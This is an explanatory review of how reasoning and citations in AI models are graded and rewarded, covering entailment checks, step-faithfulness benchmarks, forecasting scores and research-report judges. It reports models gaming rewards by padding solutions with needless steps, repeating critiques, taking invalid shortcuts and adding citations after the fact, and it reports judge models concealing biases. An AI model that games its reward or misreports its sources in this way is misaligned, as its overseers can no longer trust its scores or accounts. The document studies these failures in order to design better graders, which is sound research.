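When people write out their own reasoning, it often fails the joint entailment condition, usually because they omit a premise. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (October 2026) examined P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written solutions. For each step, the writer had listed the premises or earlier steps it relied on.

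OpenAI's o3-mini translated each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A program called Z3 then checked whether the cited premises could all be true while the step was false. If they could not, the premises entailed the step. Ansari and Liza also checked that the premises did not contradict one another, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement.

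Z3 tested 1,305 steps and found that 1,075 followed from the cited premises and 230 did not. When Ansari and Liza tested those 230 against all the premises of the problem, 191 followed. They examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to faulty human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formal premises. Faulty human reasoning therefore accounted for only 9% of the original 230 failures.

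In one problem, the premises are that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician and that he sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both bodies but cited only the premise about membership. The conclusion is sound, but like the one about the plant, it follows only from both premises together.

Another writer made a real error by concluding that a Harry Styles song was neither classical music that Max listens to nor from the 12th century. The premise was only that the song was not both, so one of the two could still be true.

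The share of recoverable failures would probably be lower for a search assistant. Ansari and Liza kept only problems whose premises determine the answer, so a missing premise could usually be found among those provided. A web search may not have returned the missing premise. A step can also follow from the full set of premises for reasons its writer never considered.

Rejecting a conclusion after one failed check would discard a good deal of sound reasoning, so a grader can run the check again with all the retrieved passages. If an answer cites only Source A for the fall in emissions per unit, but the conclusion also depends on Source B, the answer fails the check on cited premises and passes the wider one. The right correction is to add Source B. In training, an answer that passes only the wider check should earn less than full credit, because otherwise the score would not reward complete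 citation.

### How well models judge single steps

Most graders would have to use a language model for the entailment check, because Z3 cannot process prose. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a benchmark that shows how reliable such models are. A step counts as faithful in the benchmark if each of its claims is either directly supported by the passages or validly deduced from them, including by combining several passages.

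Ten models wrote about 160,000 step-by-step solutions to questions from four datasets. Two datasets have questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two have logic questions from standardised exams. Three language models judged every step. The test set consists of 437 solutions, with 2,044 steps, on which those judges disagreed. Pairs of trained annotators labelled these steps independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

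Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The annotators marked 44% to 49% of the steps as unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions and about 30% on the logic questions. Those rates overstate how often models normally go wrong, because the test set contains the cases that were hardest to judge.

The Wikipedia questions and the logic questions produced almost entirely different kinds of error. At least 97% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions involved mishandled evidence, such as an invented fact or a fact attached to the wrong person, while at least 98% of those on the logic questions were failures of reasoning, such as a conclusion stronger than its premises. This supports scoring the handling of evidence separately from the reasoning.

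The figures below are F1 scores for labelling steps as faithful or unfaithful, averaged over the four datasets.

| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 |

Small checkers do badly without special training. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from about 59 to 77 on the Wikipedia questions and from about 40 to 65 on the logic questions. Giving a checker a list of error types also helped, and Gemma's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 without it. Pham, Le and Luu excluded problems with complex arithmetic, so the scores are weak evidence of how well checkers verify calculations.

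They also used a checker of this kind in reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version of each model for correct answers only, and gave another version an extra reward for faithful steps.

| Model and reward | Logic questions (F1) | Wikipedia questions (F1) | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% |
| Correct answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% |
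| Correct answers and faithful steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% |
| Correct answers only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% |
| Correct answers and faithful steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% |

Rewarding answers alone made both models more accurate but their steps slightly less faithful. The step reward reversed that decline and raised accuracy further. The accuracy gains are more convincing evidence than the faithfulness gains, because Qwen3.5-27B was used both to measure the faithfulness of steps in this table and to help label the reward checker's training data.

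The step reward does not favour inference over copying, because a solution made up only of quotations would have no unfaithful steps. In this experiment, the reward for correct answers encourages the model to go beyond quoting and draw the conclusion.

### Whether the model used the evidence it cites

A conclusion can follow from its cited premises even if the model recalled it and added the citations afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. By that definition, systems that write an answer before searching for sources produce unfaithful citations by design. Schreieder and colleagues found such systems mainly in question answering.

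Searching for citations after writing works better for restated facts than for conclusions. A search for text that resembles "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" would probably return Source A, which mentions emissions, and miss Source B. A system that adds citations later should search for the conclusion's premises instead.

The often-repeated figure that up to 57% of citations may not reflect what the model relied on comes from Wallat and colleagues. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. If the model now cited that document, they treated the citation as a sign of word matching, because a stray phrase is not a good reason to cite a document.

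| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% |
| Judged relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

The 57% is the highest of three rates and comes from one model on one dataset. It measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that misstate where an answer came from.

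In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison with no planted words. When they added four words from the model's own sentence to a passage it had not cited, the citation moved to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia datasets, and 2.9% on RAGTruth. They changed the model, the phrase length and the counting rule, so no single difference explains the gap from 57%.

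In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. A careful support check would reject that citation, because the summary still does not state that Ledger played the Joker in the film. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words are in it.

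They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points.

A conclusion can follow from the evidence whether or not the model used that evidence to reach it. Mathematicians often guess a result and prove it later, and the proof is no less valid. How the model reached its conclusion matters more for predicting whether its next answer will be right. A model that relies on memory will be wrong when its memory is out of date, even if the sources are correct. The text may not show whether the model used its sources or its memory, so *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) alters individual components inside the model and observes how its citations change.

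### Rewarding the use of evidence

Changing the evidence during training is another way to find out whether a model depends on it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, do this with research agents that call search tools over several steps. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results were helpful and name the ones it will use. The training program then tampers with the results and measures how much the declaration changes:

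reward = *s* × (*q*′ − *q*)

*q* is the probability the agent gives to "helpful" with the real results, and *q*′ is the probability after the program changes those results. If the agent's original answer was yes, the program replaces the cited text with something off-topic and sets *s* to −1, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7. If the answer was no, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and sets *s* to +1, so a rise in probability earns a reward.

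This reward is averaged with one for well-formed citations and one for the final answer. The answer reward at first mostly measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer, then shifts towards correctness as the agent improves. On seven sets of questions, a language model judged 67.4% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct on average, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher+, an agent that had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers.

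That comparison does not isolate the effect of tampering, because the Proof-of-Use agent first learned from solutions written by GPT-5. Training on those solutions alone gave poor results, but it may have made the later training more effective. The clearest evidence that the agent attended to its sources is an example in which Ma and colleagues replaced a search result with the single word "content". An agent without this training wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent said the result was unhelpful and tried another tool.

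The reward also tests only what the agent declares. An agent could learn to spot off-topic passages without using relevant ones in its reasoning. A stricter test for an inferred claim would change a premise and keep the topic. If Source A gave 350 tonnes for 2024 instead of 300, the right conclusion would be that emissions per unit fell by an eighth, and a model that still wrote "a quarter" would not be reasoning from the source.

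Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward the link between evidence and reasoning more directly. They check whether each of a search agent's searches follows from its reasoning, whether the reasoning uses the search results properly, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Search-R1, an agent trained only for correct answers, did worst on the use of search results. Its reasoning passed that check 56% of the time on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles.

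Their method, VERITAS, adds a small reward for reasoning that uses the retrieved text, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for a correct answer. A 14-billion-parameter model supplies the judgement. It agreed with one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning that used the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
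| VERITAS, reward phased in after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| VERITAS, reward applied from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

Xu, Wu and colleagues describe the last result as reward hacking, because the measured use of evidence rose most while accuracy gained little. The evidence for that is weak, since accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's. The agent may have reasoned better without getting more answers right, or it may have learned to produce whatever the judge model scored highly. We can't tell which from the table, because the same model gave the reward and produced the scores. Like GRACE's step reward, this one can be earned as easily by summarizing the evidence as by deducing something from it.

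### Formal proof, and why prose has no equivalent

Mathematics is the strongest case for scoring a conclusion by its premises. In Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, a program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, regardless of whether it resembles a source. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that Lean accepted the proof. A citation checker could not have credited the theorem by matching it to a published statement, because the question had been open until then.

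Proof checking is attractive as a reward because it tests every step, so a fabricated step fails. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. An evaluator that checks only the final answer does this whenever the fabricated argument reaches the correct answer.

A program can check ordinary prose only after it is translated into formal statements, and the translation can introduce errors. In Ansari and Liza's study, 143 of 1,514 steps had no usable translation, mostly because the problem's formal vocabulary could not express them. Of 50 translations that had passed the entailment check, four did not mean quite the same as the original sentence. The dataset's own formal statements were also unreliable. In 354 of the 763 problems with a definite answer and readable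 formal premises, the premises did not support the stated answer.

These were short, artificial problems. A research report uses words such as "cleaner", whose meaning depends on what the reader wants to know, and relies on background knowledge that nobody has written down as axioms. Pham, Le and Luu similarly point out, in discussing how to train checkers, that a rule can determine whether a calculation is right, but someone has to interpret a step of prose before judging it.

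Some conclusions in prose can still borrow part of the rigour. For the plant, a model could extract the four figures and a program could calculate

(300 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (400 ÷ 100,000) = 0.75

The arithmetic would then be certain, and the remaining risk would lie in reading the sources.

Another advantage of formal proof is that somebody usually chooses the theorem beforehand. Lean would also accept a proof of something trivial, such as 2 + 2 = 4. A model that writes a research report chooses its own conclusions, so it can choose ones that are easy to prove.

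### Steps that look sound but do no work

Developers who train models on mathematics already see this problem. They often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, warns that if the reward model rewards steps that look plausible, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

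Valid steps can also inflate a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into needless steps when their reward included the average score per step. Suppose a solution has two correct steps and one wrong one, for a score of 67%. Splitting each correct step into four gives eight correct steps out of nine, or 89%, with the mistake still there. Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into a single step to score 1 out of 1.

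The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites further studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

The removal condition can catch most of this padding if the grader applies it to steps, deleting a step and checking whether the final conclusion still follows. The step "Output did not change, so it stayed the same" would get no credit, because the conclusion about the plant follows without it.

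A grader that counted inferred claims would have a worse version of the problem. For example, the sentence "In 2024 the plant made more units than it emitted tonnes of sulphur dioxide" combines 100,000 units from Source B with 300 tonnes from Source A. It passes the whole test because the two figures together entail it, neither source entails it alone, the question doesn't entail it, and removing either figure breaks the entailment. But the sentence is useless. A model could write hundreds like it by comparing unrelated numbers, and each would count as a new inference.

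Lee and Hockenmaier use a separate criterion, utility, to judge whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. Measuring utility usually requires a known correct answer, which may not exist for a conclusion that no source states.

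## Scoring a new conclusion by outcomes, held-back evidence or expert judgement

If the sources only make a conclusion likely, it needs a test other than entailment. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic case. One set of papers suggested that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another linked high viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. A researcher named Swanson proposed from these findings that fish oil could treat the syndrome. The papers did not entail this, because the effect on the blood might have been too small to help a patient.

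Other conclusions, such as "the plant's managers took pollution seriously", are interpretive, meaning that informed readers can disagree about them even if they accept the same facts. To score a probable or interpretive conclusion, a grader needs something besides the cited sources, such as an answer key, a later event, a document the model has not seen, or an expert's opinion.

### Known answers that need several documents

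Comparing a conclusion with a known answer is quick. Developers train search agents on puzzles that give many clues to one person, place or work. The evidence is scattered over different pages so that copying one page is not enough. The usual reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. An agent can earn the 1 by following up a few clues and guessing.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for showing the evidence. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with blanks for the names the agent has to find. After the agent answers, the grader works in three steps:

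1. A judge model looks for the missing names in the answer and drops any fact that still has a blank.
2. The judge reads all the pages the answer cites and drops any fact they do not fully support.
3. A program links facts that mention the same name, then drops any fact with no chain of links to the final answer.

The chain score is the share of facts that remain. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

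reward = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *c* × (chain score / highest chain score in the group)

Suppose two sampled answers are right, with chain scores of 40% and 80%, and 80% is the highest chain score in the group. They receive rewards of 0.85 and 1. A wrong answer with a chain score of 60% receives no reward, however well its sources support it.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 such questions. The figures below are average accuracies on four search benchmarks. In these tests, the agents could work with twice as much text as during reinforcement learning.

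| Training | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Then reward for right answers only | 28.7% | 37.0% |
| Then reward for right answers and the chain | 36.6% | 43.0% |

Rewarding right answers alone helped when the agents had only as much room as in training, but the gain disappeared when they had more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the agents had learned, which was to answer from the last few clues without checking the others.

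They also counted the connected facts on questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents had solved. A complete chain would have had about ten. The agent rewarded only for right answers connected 4.0, and the one rewarded for the chain connected 5.2. The second agent therefore linked only about half of the clues to its answer, although the pages it cited supported about two-thirds of them. Its answers were right, but the evidence it showed made them only probable.

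Removing parts of the reward from the smaller model's training shows why the reward combines correctness with support. Without the linking step, average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, as the agent learned to collect supported facts unrelated to its answer. When wrong answers could also earn the chain reward, accuracy fell to 27.1%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Rewarding support helped when it supplemented a correct conclusion, but reduced accuracy when the agent could earn that reward separately.

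The method works only for questions that already contain the facts to check. Someone who asks whether a plant's production became cleaner has not supplied such facts, and the question may have no answer key.

### Right answers from invalid shortcuts

A correct answer can come from a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*.

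To detect it, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 read each solution and vote without seeing the reference answer. No model judged its own work. The table gives the share of solutions the panel flagged. The hardest problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

| Subject | Textbook problems | Competition problems | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
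| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |

Part of the increase comes from weaker models in the two harder groups. With only the strongest model from each family, the overall rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

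Some of these answers are justified. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is certain, and a reader who only wants the primes can rely on it.

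Other shortcuts leave the answer unproved. In physics, 66% of the hacks involved guessing a formula, and in chemistry, 60% involved proposing a plausible answer and checking only that it fitted the given facts.

The detector agreed with PhD-level experts on 75.4% of the solutions they had labelled, missing 39% of the hacks and flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the detector's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms. But with those error rates, the detector would overcount hacks whenever they made up less than about 30% of solutions. The labelled sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, though, and the 2.2% rate on textbook problems suggests that false alarms are rarer on ordinary ones.

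Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let models decline to answer. Under the strictest prompt, the share of flagged answers fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. They did not use the panel's verdicts as a training reward. A model trained on those verdicts could learn shortcuts that the panel misses.

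### Forecasts and later events

A forecast needs no answer key when the model makes it, because the event will supply one. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (*p* − *y*)²

Suppose a reader asks whether the plant's emissions per unit will fall again next year, and the evidence justifies a probability of 80%.

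| Forecast | Penalty if emissions fall | Penalty if they do not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If emissions fall, the hedge of 50% costs six times as much as the justified 80%. It also costs more on average. If *q* is the true probability, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

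which is lowest when *p* = *q*. An unjustified 80% does badly. If the true probability were 50%, its expected penalty would be 0.34, against 0.25 for the hedge. A support score cannot make this distinction.

A single event is weak evidence of which forecast is better. In the example, the hedge has a 20% chance of scoring better than the justified forecast. The justified forecast's advantage averages 0.09 per question with a standard deviation of 0.24, so it would take about 28 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

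Several developers have trained models on this score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. One version of the reward gave a missing forecast a penalty of 0.25, the same as for answering 50%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight consecutive days, giving the reward after each event had resolved. The agents' accuracy on 500 test questions generally rose. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the reward over a series of forecast dates, so an agent benefits from revising its estimate as news arrives.

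The Brier score can still encourage evasive answers when a model has to name an outcome as well as a probability. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), getting a low-confidence answer right has little effect on the score, so a model has little reason to try on hard questions. After the researchers added a reward for accuracy, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples, and its accuracy improved.

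*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that too much training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that rewards are sparse and delayed, and that rewarding a model for one actual outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. Developers can avoid the delay by using past events, but the model's training data may already cover them.

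Scoring by outcomes can also reward copying. If a prediction market covers the question, a model can repeat the market price as its forecast and score well without any reasoning. To reward reasoning, a grader would have to measure how much each forecast improved on the market price when it was made.

On current evidence, AI systems are good enough at forecasting for outcome scores to be a serious test. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team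 of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A month later, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

These contests score the probability, not the explanation. A model could correctly forecast lower emissions on the assumption that the plant had fitted filters, when the plant had actually changed its fuel. Testing the explanation requires a question about the filters.

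### Hiding a document and testing whether the model anticipates it

A developer who does not want to wait for events can hold back evidence that already exists. In the filter example, the model might get the emissions and output figures and a report that the plant had ordered filters in January 2024, but not the inspection report stating whether the plant had fitted them. The model's conclusion would earn credit if it matched the inspection report.

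GIANTS applies this idea to research papers. For each of 17,839 papers, a language model picked two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined. It also described the resulting insight. The model under test is given summaries of the two earlier papers and has to predict the insight. A judge model rates how similar the prediction is to the real insight on a scale from 1 to 10.

He-Yueya and colleagues used this rating as a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model scored 4.75, which on the judge's scale means a prediction is on the right topic but misses the main contribution. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. After training, the small model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. A different model judged the final test, and its ratings of 60 predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with those of two PhD students.

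In one example, the untrained model only summarised the two papers, while the trained model proposed a mechanism connecting them. This reward therefore encourages models to go beyond their sources.

Scoring a prediction by its similarity to a hidden paper has three weaknesses. The hidden paper contains only one of many insights that the two earlier papers could have led to, so an equally good idea may score badly. A prediction also earns credit for resembling the hidden paper even if that paper is wrong. And someone who already knew the answer chose the two earlier papers, which removes the difficult step of deciding what to combine.

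The model may also have been trained on the hidden document. The test papers in GIANTS date from July 2023 onwards, but the base model was released in 2025, so its training data could include many of them. Memory alone does not explain the improvement, since the base model had been trained on the same texts before it received any further training. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which models recover a paper's idea from the earlier work it cites, replaces the references with anonymous labels and requires each hypothesis to cite some of them. Because hiding a paper from the prompt does not remove it from the model's memory, the benchmark also compares results for papers published before and after each model's training data ends.

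Results can become public before they are formally published. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report, and possibly in the press. It excluded every paper whose results might have been available before its cut-off date.

Vague conclusions can also get high similarity scores. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had several systems propose research questions in astronomy from older literature, then compared the questions with papers from 2021 to 2026. The questions from a directly prompted language model were the most similar to the later papers (0.73, against 0.59 to 0.67 for the other systems). But later research partly answered 90% of them and fully answered none, because they were so broad and vague. A grader should therefore check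 whether the hidden document confirms or refutes a specific claim, as well as whether it covers the same subject.

### How research benchmarks rate insight

There may be no event or document that can settle an interpretive conclusion, so scoring it depends on judgement. In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues rate a report's quality separately from its citations. A judge model writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes the insight rating as covering analysis, novelty and depth "beyond simple information aggregation". Copied sentences should therefore add little to the insight score.

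The judge scores each report alongside a reference report, and the result is

score = report's points / (report's points + reference's points)

A score of 50 therefore means that the two are equally good. These are some of the results from 2025:

| System | Insight | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 22.8 | 94.0% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 37.7 | 93.7% | 32 |
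| Perplexity Deep Research | 39.4 | 90.2% | 31 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 45.3 | 78.0% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.5 | 81.4% | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of the 16 systems and one of the lowest insight scores. Across all of them, though, the correlation between the two measures is only about −0.25, which could easily be chance. The citation check also uses only one page at a time, so it may penalise reports that draw conclusions from several pages.

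Overall scores have risen since 2025, when the best was 48.9. Du and colleagues listed a top score of 56.2 in April 2026, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.0 for a system called DuMate-DeepResearch. The overall score combines the four quality ratings and leaves out citation accuracy, so the increase does not show whether citations have improved.

*DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from requests to Perplexity's research agent and uses expert-written rubrics to grade accuracy, depth, presentation and citation quality. In June 2026, the tracker Steel.dev listed Claude Mythos 5 first on the benchmark, at 86.4%. Anthropic ran that evaluation itself, with another Claude model as the judge. The score combines all four qualities, so anyone comparing how well systems reason would need the separate scores.

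Training can raise the insight rating without using it as a reward. Zhang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent, trained on puzzles with known answers, scored 28.9 for insight on DeepResearch Bench before reinforcement learning, 31.7 with the reward for right answers alone, and 35.9 with the chain reward. This is encouraging because the agent had no chance to learn what the insight judge scores highly.

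Other developers train on rubrics directly. Zhu and colleagues use rubrics with two types of criteria. "Factual" criteria come with supporting documents. "Logical" criteria, which cover comparison, synthesis and reasoning, have none, so the judge must decide from the report alone whether the reasoning is good. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat DR Tulu, a similar model, with about one-thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. That comparison covers whole reports and does not show how much the logical criteria contributed.

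### How far to trust the judges

On DeepResearch Bench, the judge model and human experts preferred the same report in 71.3% of pairs, while two experts agreed in 68.4%. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another expert, but that is a modest standard, since guessing would give 50%. The comparison used 50 tasks in Chinese and reports from only four systems.

Experts struggle even with factual claims. *DeepFact* (2026) asked specialists to check important and risky claims in research reports within their own fields. They were right on 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known labels. A developer who treats one expert's verdict as the truth could train a model on many errors.

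An answer's appearance also affects how models judge it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three model judges pairs of answers with the same content, but one copy also had source labels or similar marks of evidence. The correct verdict was therefore a tie. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels had a stronger effect than added length or evidence text.

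The judges picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time, even when the wrong one had citations. Their bias toward citations matters most when both answers are acceptable but differ in the quality of their reasoning, as is usual with probable and interpretive conclusions.

Telling the judge to ignore citations removes the bias but can make it overlook differences in reasoning. In one test, both answers in each pair were correct, but the plain one gave a complete chain of reasoning and the one with citations left out a step. Human annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs, while model judges under strict instructions often called a tie. Zhao and colleagues got better results by using one model call to rewrite both answers as plain records of their conclusions, reasoning steps and gaps, and another to compare the records. The judges then chose the better answer 96.5% to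 100% of the time.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers between answers that all had citations. With length and content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Among four model judges, variety had a larger effect, raising the chance by 5 to 8 points, even though the judges could not open the sources. The effect of more citations ranged from none to a drop of 13 points. The drop is compatible with the experiment on identical answers, which compared having citations with having none. Neither study tested whether confident wording has a similar effect.

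A judge's explanation may not reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert or a human, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. Swapping the labels and asking again would expose the bias.

### Which signal suits which conclusion

The table below rates how well each signal works for each type of conclusion, based on the evidence so far. The last column shows how each signal was used in the studies discussed.

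| Signal | Deductive | Probable | Interpretive | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment from premises | Strong | None | None | Training reward for single reasoning steps |
| Known answer alone | Good, but shortcuts pass | Good, but shortcuts pass | None | Training reward |
| Known answer with a cited chain | Strong | Good | None | Training reward (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Check for invalid shortcuts | Moderate | Untested | None | Evaluation and prompting only (Ren and colleagues) |
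| Later event | Rarely needed | Strong over many forecasts | Only if restated as a prediction | Training reward (*FutureWorld* and others) |
| Hidden document | Rarely needed | Good, if the model has not read it | Weak, since it favours one author's view | Training reward (He-Yueya and colleagues); evaluation only in *Reconstruction* |
| Rubric with a model judge | Weak alone | Moderate | Moderate, but open to bias | Training reward (Zhu and colleagues) |
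| Insight rating against a reference report | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, but open to bias | Evaluation only (Du and colleagues) |
| Expert's verdict | Good, but slow | Moderate | Moderate, since experts disagree | Evaluation only |
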